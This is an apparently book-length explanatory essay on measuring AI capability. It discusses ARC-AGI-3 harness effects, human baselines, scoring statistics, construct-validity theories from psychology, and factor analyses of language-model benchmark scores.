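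Testers must also judge how hard to try to get a good performance out of a system, which researchers call elicitation. A tester who had used only the Standard harness at medium effort would have reported 38.6% and badly underrated Astra. But someone who tries many settings and reports the best result will sometimes be reporting luck. ARC Prize does only one run per setting, so the difference between 98.4% and 99.9% may be chance. According to TNW, Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy use "benchmaxxing" to mean rerunning evaluations under different conditions until the number improves.

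ARC Prize's policy limits each run to $10,000, yet all eight runs in the table cost more. If the foundation had stopped each run at that limit, the scores would presumably have been lower.

### Which score is the model's?

The case for 62.7% is that it can be compared with other models' scores. Sol scored 7.8% with the Standard harness, so the like-for-like improvement is from 7.8% to 62.7%. Many news reports instead compared 7.8% with 99.9%, and TNW admits that it did too. ARC Prize began verifying scores partly because companies' self-reported scores differed in data, prompting and other ways. A plain harness also makes a model's weaknesses easier to see, and needing special help to remember a plan is arguably a weakness.

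A harness can also contribute to a model's score. Nvidia built one that took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level. That result measures Claude and the harness together, so it doesn't show how much of the achievement was Nvidia's.

The case for the 99.9% score is that the Standard harness handicaps the model. OpenAI trains its models to keep their private reasoning as they work, and its customers use them that way in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool. Testing the model without that reasoning is like testing a chess player who has to forget her plans after every move. The adapter's features are also general and available to any developer, so it is hard to see how they could give the model hints about the games.

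TNW concludes that an "assembled system" scored 99.9%, whereas the product on sale is a model. The 62.7% score also came from an assembled system, because the Standard harness is software too and a model with no harness couldn't play at all. ARC Prize says in its policy that the two harnesses "answer different evaluation questions", and it now publishes both results.

The higher score seems to be the better evidence of what Astra can do, because on Harding and Sharadin's account a model has a capability if it succeeds reliably under some suitable conditions. The lower score is evidence of how much Astra depends on how its memory is set up. A shared harness is usually fairer for ranking models, though it may still suit one company's models better than another's. The dependence on memory features persisted into December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra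 scored 100% that month, but only with a provider adapter.

### Compared with which people?

A score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 means that a system beat every level of every game at least as efficiently as the median human player. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes the 458 members of the public whose results set this baseline. They came to a testing centre in San Francisco for 90 minutes, and ARC Prize paid them about $130 plus $5 for each game they solved. They had one attempt at each game, with the same information the models get.

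ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people solved each one, usually out of about ten who tried. A typical person could not necessarily solve them all. On the 25 public games, people completed the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game solved it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did. Using the same data, OpenAI estimated that the average tester would have scored 48% on the scale that ARC Prize uses for models.

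A journalist could therefore truthfully write that people solve every game or that the average person scores 48%. Astra's 62.7% looks good only against the average. Even that comparison is rough, because the 48% comes from the public games, which are harder than the semi-private ones.

ARC Prize has also changed how it calculates scores. It used to compare the number of moves a system needed on each level with the second-best person's number, but a single lucky run could then set the standard for everyone. It now uses the median person, which changes what it means to match "the human baseline". It also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that one weak level wouldn't spoil an otherwise excellent game. The changes raised scores by only about half a point.

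This study is unusually large for an AI benchmark. By contrast, the human baseline in *PsycheMME* (2026), a test of social understanding in videos, comes from five people.

### Marking and averaging

A program can tell whether a player has finished a game level, but marking an essay or a legal memo is much harder, and human graders are less consistent than people tend to assume. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites a study in which 28 graders using the same marking guide showed almost no agreement. When they marked the same work again, they were inconsistent with their own earlier marks. In a British clinical examination for doctors, the examiners' strictness alone changed about one in 25 pass-or-fail results. When a person or another AI system marks a model's memo, the score therefore depends partly on who or what marks it.

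Testers then combine the marks. The five people in the *PsycheMME* baseline scored 85.27% if every answer counts equally, and 84.82% if each of the eight abilities counts equally. The choice makes little difference there, but it can matter a lot for a system that is much better at some abilities than others. On a test with 90 mathematics questions and 10 memory questions, a model that gets all the mathematics questions right and all the memory questions wrong scores 90% by question and 50% by ability.

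Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* that even a plain average assumes a theory of what ability is. The theory is usually the one that psychologists call classical test theory, in which an observed score φ is a true score θ plus a random error ε:

φ = θ + ε

On some theories of test scores, measurement errors average out to zero and every question is equally informative. On others, such as those that treat ability as a latent variable, two models can get the same number of questions right and still differ in ability, because one of them answered harder questions correctly.

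An average score can also stay almost the same while scores on individual questions change. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 comparisons, scores on individual questions typically changed by nearly seven percentage points, but overall scores typically changed by less than one because gains on some questions offset losses on others.

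### Chance and wording

Suppose a system gets 90 out of 100 independent tasks right. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so the system's true success rate on tasks of this kind is probably between 84% and 96%. If another system scores 93% on a similar test, the two could easily be equally good.

The interval is correct only if the tasks are independent. If the 100 tasks are 25 groups of four near-copies, and the system always gets all four right or all four wrong, the testers have only 25 separate results, and the interval widens to about 12 points either way. The levels of an ARC-AGI-3 game share rules, so they aren't fully independent either.

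A perfect record leaves some uncertainty too. If a system has no failures in *n* independent tasks, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is roughly 3/*n*, which is 1% for 300 tasks and 0.1% for 3,000. Reynolds imagines a law firm that will accept defects in at most 3% of its memos and checks 200 of them. One defect gives an upper bound of 2.35%, which is within the firm's limit, but two give 3.11%, so the firm can't rule out a defect rate above 3%.

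These bounds apply only to the kind of task tested, so finding no failures on 300 employment contracts puts no bound on failures in divorce cases.

Adding more tasks reduces sampling error but doesn't correct errors that all push the score in the same direction. Jo and Wilson point out that each benchmark question usually has only one wording, and that the same few people often write all the questions. If a model does badly with their style, a thousand more questions in that style won't correct the score. Testers can reword each question in several ways and average the results, though they then have to decide which rewordings are natural.

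On some questions, some models are less sensitive to wording than people are. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) reports that on one set of questions about values, people answered consistently across rewordings about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for eight of the nine models. On a survey question about politics, reversing the order of the options shifted people's answers by about 4 points. The same change shifted one model's answers by more than 10 points but barely affected several others. These questions concern opinions rather than abilities, but the results suggest that testers should measure each model's sensitivity to wording instead of assuming it.

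### Right once and right every time

Most benchmarks count how often a system succeeds on a single try, or whether it succeeds at least once in several. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) also measures how consistently it succeeds. The test has 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants.

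*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports results for 18 models. The best five were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try and scored 100% with several chances at each question family. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 85.8%, with GPT-6.2 Astra highest at 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between best and consistent performance ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

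A system that gets each answer right 97% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, gets four in a row right only about 89% of the time, so some drop is expected. But the errors in this exam were concentrated in visual perception, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped much less on visual problems than it did with text.

The exam probably overstates how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues selected for failure. They kept an initial question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries and the failure would strike people as absurd.

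Whether to use a model's best result over many attempts or its consistency across them depends on the purpose. A mathematician with a proof checker can let a model try a hundred times and keep the one proof that works, but a hospital pharmacist who can't check every dose needs a system that is right every time.

### When sound steps don't make a sound chain

People rarely stop at a score. They infer a general ability from it, then expect a product built on the model to do some job well. Reynolds argues that someone can have good grounds for each step and still lack good grounds for the whole chain. In his notation, where Warr(C) means that an inference C has enough support:

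Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

Suppose a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when testers supply the relevant documents, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in memos from a legal research tool. These findings don't show that the checked memos are reliable, because the benchmark didn't test searching and the lawyers' figure covers only invented citations. Both findings could be true even if a fifth of the checked memos were defective because the tool had overlooked an important case.

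Companies advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools drew on real legal databases. Researchers later found hallucinations in the answers to more than 17% of queries.

A chain can fail even when two studies cover the same systems and the same tasks. Suppose that systems with higher benchmark scores write fewer defective drafts, and that lawyers catch 90% of defects overall. If the best systems mostly leave out cases, which is hard to notice, while the worst mostly invent them, lawyers will catch fewer than 90% of the best systems' defects. Let B be the benchmark score, D the state of the draft and Z the state of the final memo. The prediction people want is

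P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D, B) × P(D | B),

where the sum runs over the possible states of the draft. The study of the lawyers supplies only P(Z | D), which ignores the benchmark score. Using it instead is generally safe only if the score makes no further difference once we know the state of the draft.

This differs from the rule that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link because, Reynolds argues, that rule assumes the links connect. With AI, different groups often produce the evidence in separate studies, and someone else combines the results later.

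The same thing can happen with ARC-AGI-3. Someone might reason that Astra with the adapter learned new games as efficiently as people, so Astra learns as efficiently as people, so it would learn an office job as fast as a new employee. The first step ignores the adapter, and the second treats short games on a grid like months of work among colleagues. ARC Prize didn't go that far. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

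Testing a system in more subjects doesn't by itself show that it has general ability. A system that passes tests in law, mathematics, coding and spatial reasoning may have general ability, or it may just be good at short, self-contained tasks in familiar formats. To tell which, testers have to vary the format and length of the tasks, or try the system directly on other kinds of work. A law firm can check a sample of its own finished memos instead of relying on test scores. Someone who claims that a system is AGI can't do the same, because the claim covers far more kinds of work than anyone could sample.

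## What a capability score refers to

Testers who agree on the tasks, the harness and the marking may still disagree about what a model's score of 70% measures. One may call it a measure of reasoning, while another calls it only a record of how the model did on these puzzles. Psychologists have had the same argument about intelligence tests for about a century, and AI researchers have begun to adopt their answers.

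### The procedure as the concept

The physicist Percy Bridgman reached pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him, and all the existing pressure gauges failed. He had to devise new ones and began to wonder what "pressure" meant where nobody could measure it. Bridgman (1927), in *The Logic of Modern Physics*, answered that a concept is "synonymous with a corresponding set of operations". Length, for example, is what people find when they lay a rod along an object repeatedly and count. Nobody can lay rods to the Moon, so astronomers time a beam of light instead. Bridgman thought that a different set of operations was strictly a different concept and should have a different name.

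According to operationalism, the claim "this system has general ability" is partly a stipulation and partly an observation. Someone stipulates that general ability is the result of a particular test, and anyone can then run the test and observe the result without inferring anything.

A drawback of operationalism is that two tests can never disagree about the same thing. Suppose a model gets full marks on the battery that Hendrycks and colleagues describe but does badly on ARC-AGI-3. For an operationalist, each test defines its own "general ability", so the results conflict no more than a person's age and weight do, and it makes no sense to ask, as most people would, which is the better guide to the model's general ability. Operationalism also leads to a large number of concepts. Bridgman wanted people to treat every detail of a procedure as important until experiments showed otherwise, even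 whether someone measuring a moving streetcar jumps on from behind or from in front. The choice of harness changed GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 37 points, so by his standard the two harnesses define two concepts.

Operationalism also excludes most of what people want "general" to mean. A claim that a system is AGI is mostly about tasks that nobody has given it, and Bridgman accepted that, strictly, "we cannot make statements at all about regions as yet untouched" by experiment.

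Philosophers had largely rejected operationalism by the middle of the twentieth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009). Donald Gillies objected that operationalism makes it pointless to ask whether a test is any good, because a test that defines a concept measures it perfectly, however carelessly someone designed the test. People also usually mean more by a word than any one procedure. The psychologist Edward Tolman, for instance, defined a rat's hunger as the time since its last feeding. Cronbach and Meehl pointed out in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) that a researcher who thinks of hunger as the body's need for food won't accept this definition, because it ignores how much energy the rat has used.

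Bridgman's partial reply was to let people keep one name for two procedures if the results agreed wherever both procedures worked, though he regarded this as a practical convenience. Later psychologists treated operational definitions as provisional tools for getting a study started. Bridgman's rule would be useful in AI, where developers replace benchmarks that have become too easy, much as he replaced his gauges. They could check whether the old and new tests rank models in the same order, using models that both tests can tell apart. But taking such agreement as a sign that both tests measure the same ability is an inference, and it goes beyond strict operationalism.

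### A place in a network of laws

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl were interested in constructs such as anxiety, for which psychologists had no procedure they all accepted as a definition. They proposed that a construct gets its meaning from the laws that connect it to other constructs and to things people can observe. They called this system of laws a nomological network. A test has construct validity to the extent that its results fit the network.

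In one of their examples, students who score high on a certain test also sweat more when told they have failed an exam. The correlation is 0.50, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. Further studies fit anxiety well but not ambition. High scorers seem tense to their friends (0.45) and think less efficiently during painful electric shocks (0.55), and their scores have almost nothing to do with their social class or career aims.

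On this account, people infer general ability from a pattern of results and can revise the inference. To agree on it, they need roughly the same network. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one psychologist who uses "aggressiveness" for open assaults and another who includes hidden hostility. Evidence that convinces the second psychologist that a test measures aggressiveness may not convince the first. Arguments over AGI often go the same way when one side is thinking of economic work and the other of learning.

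Denny Borsboom (2003), in *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, objects that psychologists have no networks detailed enough for this purpose. If intelligence is whatever goes with more general knowledge and less criminal behaviour, then many other things fit the description, including some that are plainly not intelligence. He calls what psychologists have "nomological sketchwork". Sixty years after the proposal, few researchers were using it as its inventors intended. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, reports that few psychologists use networks to quantify validity, so nobody knows how valid many popular psychological measures are.

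### A human network for language models

The philosopher Timo Freiesleben argues in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) that the approach suits language models better than it suits people. Psychologists struggle to build rich networks because they can't easily give the same people dozens of long tests, whereas a tester can give one model thousands of tasks. The approach also lets researchers say what they mean by "reasoning" without first showing that anything inside a model corresponds to the word.

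He proposes that researchers draw up the network before writing any benchmark. For reasoning, he starts from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the classification of human abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues also use. In that theory, reasoning covers several narrower tasks, such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. Researchers would write a benchmark for each task and check that its results agree with those of other benchmarks for the same task. They would then combine the results into a reasoning score and compare it, across many models, with scores for other abilities. In people, reasoning tends to correlate with working memory (holding information in mind while using it) and should correlate only weakly with emotional intelligence. If the models' scores follow the same pattern, the benchmark measures reasoning "relative to" that network.

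If the scores don't fit, the benchmark or the network could be wrong, and the data alone don't show which. Freiesleben cites studies suggesting that some language models are very good at reasoning and very poor at working memory. He would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because AI researchers are only beginning to check them as carefully as psychologists check their tests.

The weakest part of Freiesleben's case is its reliance on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which describes patterns in human test results. Nobody has shown that a language model's abilities should follow the same patterns. Freiesleben acknowledges this, but defends the theory as a well-tested starting point that keeps words like "reasoning" close to their everyday meaning. He thinks a network for language models may eventually look different.

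That defence justifies starting with the human theory, but it doesn't settle when to stop using it. If researchers keep the human network whatever they find, they will judge a machine that reasons well but has differently organised abilities to be a poor reasoner, or judge its test to be a poor one. If they revise the network to fit the machines, then, as Freiesleben says, they change what "reasoning" means. Whether a model can reason in the sense that people can would then depend partly on how researchers choose to define the word. The problem would be larger for general ability, because it involves the relations among all the abilities in the network.

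### The argument from a score

Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, argues in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity applies to how people interpret test scores, not to the test itself. An interpretation is more or less valid depending on the evidence for it. Michael Kane later turned this idea into a procedure in which people set out the whole argument from score to conclusion and then test its assumptions.

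Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply Kane's approach to AI. They write the argument as

M(F) ∧ A → I,

where M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models, A is the set of additional assumptions, and I is the conclusion. One of their examples is ImageNet, a benchmark in which models sort pictures into fixed classes. To conclude that a model will do equally well on new pictures of the same kind, researchers need assumptions about sampling, such as that the test pictures were independent of the model. They need further assumptions to conclude that the model will do well on other sets of pictures, and more again to say that the field has got better at image classification in general. If the evidence for an assumption is weak, they should narrow the conclusion.

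Messick says a test can mislead by leaving out part of the construct or by letting something irrelevant affect the scores. For example, a history exam with very difficult wording gives poor readers scores that are too low, and a reading test with a famous passage gives scores that are too high to people who already know it. Similarly, leaked questions make an AI benchmark easier for reasons unrelated to the construct, and OpenAI in effect complained that the Standard harness made ARC-AGI-3 harder for such reasons by discarding a model's reasoning.

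What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct, though. Messick's example is skill at explaining mathematics, which may be irrelevant to mathematical knowledge but is part of what American mathematics teachers call "mathematical power". Similarly, a model's need for special help remembering its plans may be irrelevant to whether it can work out the rules of a game, but is highly relevant to whether it can work unaided.

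On the argument-based account, people infer general ability, and they have to say for which tasks and for what purpose. A company may have enough evidence to let a model answer customers' emails, but a government would need far stronger evidence to judge whether the same model has reached AGI.

Critics complain that this makes validity cover too much. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that Messick's followers have conflated what a score means with whether people should use it for a given purpose. Shepard (2016) defends the broader notion, which includes important aspects of test use. Cizek's distinction is worth keeping for AGI. If a contract pays out when a system reaches a certain score, people have more reason to scrutinize the test, but the contract doesn't change what the system can do.

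Freiesleben objects instead that a careful argument about reasoning still needs an account of what reasoning is. Kane himself thinks that arguments about theoretical constructs usually need a network to support them. Freiesleben and Zezulka combine the rival accounts, using Kane's method to decide what people are entitled to conclude and an account like Borsboom's to explain what would make the conclusion true.

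### An attribute that causes the scores

Borsboom thinks most of this literature has complicated a simple question. *The concept of validity*, by Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, gives two conditions for a valid test. The attribute the test is meant to measure must exist, and differences in that attribute must cause differences in the results. If either condition fails, the test measures something else or nothing.

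Correlations can't replace the second condition. People's height and weight correlate at about 0.80, but a scale doesn't measure height. The loudness of thunder and the brightness of lightning may even correlate perfectly, because both depend on the same discharge and its distance, but a microphone still doesn't measure light. Benchmark scores could likewise rise together because developers keep giving their models more of every kind of training.

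On this account, whether a system has general ability doesn't depend on anyone's test, and people infer it from the scores. Borsboom separates validity, which a test has or lacks, from validation, the work of finding out whether a test is valid. He also separates validity from precision, so a noisy benchmark could be valid for general ability, and a very consistent one could be measuring familiarity with puzzles instead.

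Freiesleben objects that it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to have reasoning as an inner attribute, beyond behaving as reasoning people do. He still thinks it would be too strict to conclude that benchmarks don't measure reasoning in models at all, since talk of capabilities helps people predict what models will do. Borsboom could answer that useful predictions don't show what a test measures. He notes that an intelligence test comes in a big heavy box that is useful for hitting people, but this usefulness isn't evidence that the test measures intelligence.

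Interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of AI models, could help to settle what a capability score refers to. If researchers found a mechanism that a model used in mathematics, law and planning, they could switch it off and see whether the model got worse at all three while still recalling facts normally. Psychologists have only crude versions of this experiment. Cronbach and Meehl mention a study in which patients who had undergone brain surgery did worse on a maze test but not on ordinary verbal tests. The researcher took this as evidence that the maze was the better measure of planning.

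Such experiments would also fill a gap in Borsboom's account. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, by Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, points out that a cause of differences between people need not operate the same way within each person. Genes explain much of the difference in height among adults, but it makes no sense to say that they account for the first 140 centimetres of one adult's height. Similarly, a study of a hundred models might show that an attribute explains why some models score higher than others, without showing how any one of them produces its answers. A claim that a system is AGI is about that one system, and interpretability researchers can study systems individually.

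According to Freiesleben, interpretability researchers have so far mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as facts about Paris, the idea of the Golden Gate Bridge, or addition. They might find that a model handles mathematics and law through unrelated mechanisms that happen to work well. The model could then be useful for nearly everything even though no single attribute causes its scores.

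Some published scores aren't presented as measures of a single cause. Borsboom (2006) criticises personality researchers for treating summaries of test scores as biological causes. A summary can be like a cost-of-living index, which rises when rents rise but doesn't cause the increase. The AGI Score that Hendrycks and colleagues calculate is similar, because it is a weighted total of scores for ten separate abilities. The abilities and weights they stipulate could be sensible, but a high total isn't by itself evidence that one general ability lies behind all ten.

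### How people came to read temperature off a dial

The history of temperature can support each of these accounts. According to Cronbach and Meehl, people first trusted mercury thermometers because the mercury mostly rose when things felt hotter. People also agreed on the readings, and used them to find regularities they had missed by touch, such as that samples of the same material melt at nearly the same temperature. Finally, physicists explained heat as the motion of tiny particles, which accounted for the expansion of the mercury. By then touch, the original standard, had become a minor and unreliable source of evidence.

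Hasok Chang describes a difficulty in measuring temperature in his book *Inventing Temperature* (2004). To know whether mercury expands evenly as it warms, people had to compare its expansion with the true temperature, but they could not find the true temperature without a thermometer. Thermometers filled with different liquids disagreed between the freezing and boiling points of water, even when their makers had set them to match at both.

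In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault tested thermometers without assuming that any type was right. He checked whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, so they couldn't all be correct. Air thermometers agreed much better, even when he varied how much air they contained. This ruled out some of the alternatives but didn't prove that air thermometers were right. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then used the theory of heat engines to define temperature without reference to any particular substance. Physicists could correct their instruments against that definition.

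General ability meets some of the conditions that made this possible. People had a rough idea of it before they had tests, and benchmark scores often match that idea, since models that impress their users also tend to score well. When a program marks the answers, everyone can agree on the score.

Measurements of general ability don't yet pass anything like Regnault's test. The same model got very different scores on the same games when run in two different harnesses, and tests of supposedly general ability can rank the same systems differently. Researchers also have no theory like Thomson's to explain why a system with a given amount of general ability must get a particular score.

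People do not yet trust AI benchmarks the way Cronbach and Meehl trusted intelligence tests. If a child scores 135 on an intelligence test and three teachers call the child stupid, Cronbach and Meehl would accept the score and look for what had misled the teachers. When a model scores very well on a benchmark but disappoints experienced users, many people doubt the benchmark. They may well be right to, and while such doubts persist, nobody can read general ability directly from a test score.

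The comparison with temperature also assumes that general ability is a single quantity. Temperature turned out to be one, so measurements of it agreed more closely as instruments improved. If general ability is several abilities under one name, scores from different tests will agree less as the tests improve.

### Order and amount

Even a valid test's scores may carry less information than they appear to. In 1946 Stanley Smith Stevens, a leading promoter of operationalism in psychology, sorted scales by what their numbers mean. On an ordinal scale the numbers show only order. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness puts diamond at 10 and corundum at 9, but it doesn't show how much harder diamond is. On an interval scale equal differences represent equal amounts, so a rise from 10°C to 20°C is as large as one from 20°C to 30°C. The zero point is still arbitrary, so 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C.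 Ratios make sense only on a scale with a true zero, such as the Kelvin scale.

If scores show only order, which system has the higher average can depend on the numbers testers choose. Suppose system A scores 5 on each of two tests, while system B scores 2 on one and 9 on the other. B has the higher average, 5.5 to 5. But the testers could have written 6 instead of 9, since 6 is still more than 5. B's average would then be 4, and A would be ahead.

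This problem also affects benchmark scores, even though they are counts. A system that answers 80 questions correctly need not have twice the ability of one that answers 40, since the extra questions could be slightly harder than the others or enormously harder. Percentiles, which Morris and colleagues use for their levels of AGI, show only where a system ranks among people.

The Australian psychologist Joel Michell makes the more basic objection that psychologists assume attributes such as intelligence are quantities, with amounts that could in principle be added and compared. He argues that this is a hypothesis that might be false, since people can sometimes rank things that don't come in amounts. Michell partly blames Stevens, who defined measurement so broadly, as assigning numerals according to a rule, that psychologists could call their scores measurements without testing the hypothesis.

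Mathematicians and psychologists have developed ways to test whether intelligence is a quantity. Roughly, they check whether a test-taker's ability and a question's difficulty trade off consistently enough to behave like quantities. Borsboom considers the strict version too demanding because it leaves no room for chance in people's answers and requires more experimental control than psychologists usually have. His objection weakens the case for requiring that test, but it isn't evidence that intelligence is a quantity.

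If systems fall into a single order of general ability, a tester can place one above a chosen threshold without knowing the size of the steps on the scale. Saying that a system is halfway to AGI, or that progress towards it has doubled in speed, also assumes that the steps are equal.

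## Whether test scores reveal one general ability

AI models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, even when the subjects seem to have little in common. People's results on mental tests follow the same pattern, and in 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman explained it by proposing that every such test draws partly on one general ability. If something similar explains the scores of AI models, then general ability could be a single quantity, as temperature turned out to be, and AGI could be a particular amount of it. Researchers have looked for this quantity in the scores of thousands of models, using statistical methods that psychologists developed to study people's test scores.

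### From scores to an ability

The factor model treats a score as the effect of an ability plus an error:

x = λf + e

Here x is a model's score on one test and f is the model's ability. The loading, λ (lambda), is how strongly the score depends on that ability. The error, e, covers everything else that affected the score, such as luck or an odd feature of the test. Researchers usually express x and f as distances from the average, in standard deviations. If a model's ability is 2 and a test's loading is 0.9, the formula predicts a score of 1.8. If the model scores 1.5 instead, the error is −0.3.

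Researchers can't observe f, a latent variable, but they can estimate it because the formula limits how the tests can correlate. If the errors on different tests are unrelated, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72. Researchers look for loadings that reproduce the whole table of correlations. Sometimes no such loadings exist. For example, the mathematics tests might correlate with each other more strongly than one factor can explain, and the researchers would then add a second factor for mathematics.

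A straight-line formula can predict scores above 100%. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, avoids this by using an S-shaped curve:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P(correct) is the chance that a test-taker gets a particular question right, and exp(z) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power z. The test-taker's ability is θ (theta), and the question's difficulty is b. The question's discrimination, a, determines how quickly the chance of a correct answer rises as ability passes difficulty.

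If a question has a = 1 and b = 0, a test-taker with an ability of 0 has a 1/(1 + 1), or 50%, chance of answering correctly. An ability of 1 gives 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73%, and an ability of 2 gives about 88%. If a were 3, an ability of 1 would give about 95%. For multiple-choice questions, researchers often add a minimum chance to account for lucky guesses, such as 25% when there are four options.

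### No human level on the scale

Suppose someone adds 100 to every test-taker's ability and to every question's difficulty. The formula uses only the difference between the two, and

(θ + 100) − (b + 100) = θ − b,

so no prediction changes. A test-taker with an ability of 101 has the same 73% chance on a question of difficulty 100 as one with an ability of 1 has on a question of difficulty 0. No set of answers, however large, could show which numbers are right.

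Whoever builds the scale must therefore choose its zero point. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense about everyday sentences, and GPT-5 scored about 2.65. The research organisation Epoch AI, where several of them work, now scores GPT-5 at 150 on an index developed from the same research.

An IQ of 100 means average because psychologists gave the test to many people and set their average score at 100. A scale built only from AI models' scores has no such reference point, so finding the human level on it requires giving people the same questions.

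The size of the steps is partly a choice too. With a = 1, we can replace θ with X = exp(θ) and b with Y = exp(b), and the formula becomes

P(correct) = X / (X + Y)

The predictions and the order of the models stay the same, but abilities of 0, 1 and 2 become 1, 2.7 and 7.4. A series of models that improved steadily on the old scale would improve faster and faster on the new one.

### A cause or a total

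An ability inferred from a factor model is different from an index that someone computes by adding scores up, such as the AGI Score that Hendrycks and colleagues use. An index has the form

I = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where the x's are scores and the w's are weights that someone has chosen. An index can be badly designed or useless, but if the arithmetic is right, then the system really does have that value on the index. If Hendrycks and colleagues doubled the weight on long-term memory, where GPT-5 scored zero, its total would fall although GPT-5 had not changed. An inferred ability is supposed to explain the scores, so people can be wrong about how much of it a system has, or about whether it exists.

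Even when a factor model fits well, the factor may not be an ability. Among children aged five to fifteen, vocabulary correlates with the distance they can jump, since both increase with age. A factor analysis of many such measurements would find a strong general factor that was mostly age. The amount of training, T, could play the same role for AI models. The formula x = λT + e could then describe the scores as well as x = λf + e, even if training improved a hundred unrelated skills separately.

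### A general factor in 591 models

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) looked for a general factor in the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and removed near-duplicates because they might have inflated the correlations. Every pair of tests correlated positively, and the average correlation was 0.73, against about 0.45 to 0.50 in people. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in the models' scores, compared with 40% to 50% in people.

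The researchers had predicted a different structure, with four separate abilities and a general one above them, but that version gave impossible results, including negative variances. Versions with one or two factors fitted poorly. They then built another, with a general factor and a smaller one for knowledge and reading, which fitted acceptably after they allowed for some tests being unusually similar. This structure may well be right, but researchers would need new data to test it because it was found only after the other versions failed.

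The tests were also rather alike. Nine of the twelve came from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and none measured spatial ability, short-term memory or speed. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that this similarity may have strengthened the factor, which is one reason they call the factor "artificial general ability" instead of artificial general intelligence. They also couldn't tell whether it reflected intelligence or only achievement, meaning expertise the models had picked up in training.

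A general factor doesn't show that test-takers have reached a high level of ability. Researchers have found one in dogs, for example. Factor analysis uses only the differences between test-takers, so a test on which every model scores zero has no effect on the result. A single factor could therefore account for nearly all the variation in AI models' scores even if none of the models could store new long-term memories, which people do every day.

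### Is the factor just size?

Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, tended to score higher on the general factor (a correlation of 0.54). Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the factor is a stand-in for model size. He analysed 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, such as detecting sarcasm and identifying the shape that a piece of code draws. One factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared, and model size (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 47% of the variation in that factor.

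These results support a weaker conclusion than he draws. Size explains less than half of the factor. When Kearns removed the effect of size from every task's scores, the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48, which is about what psychologists find in people.

The dominant factor did split into smaller ones in Kearns's preferred version of the analysis, where the largest factor accounted for 41% of the shared variation. He takes this as a sign that size had created the illusion of a general factor. But that version also replaced straight lines with S-shaped curves. When he used the curves without information about size, the largest factor again accounted for 41%, so the curves seem to have caused the split.

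The factor could be an ability even if it were very closely linked to size, just as children's vocabularies are real even though they grow with age. Larger models may score higher because they have more general ability, or because size improves many unrelated skills at once. Kearns accepts that his data can't establish causation, and suggests investigating it by intervening on the mechanisms inside models.

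### Two tests that disagree

Companies don't publish the sizes of most leading models, so *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used release dates instead. The data came from a public leaderboard in July 2026, and the main analysis covers the 96 entries with scores on all 12 benchmarks. An entry is a model at a particular setting, such as high reasoning effort. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or long jobs with software tools, and Zhu wanted to know whether these economic benchmarks measure anything the other eight don't.

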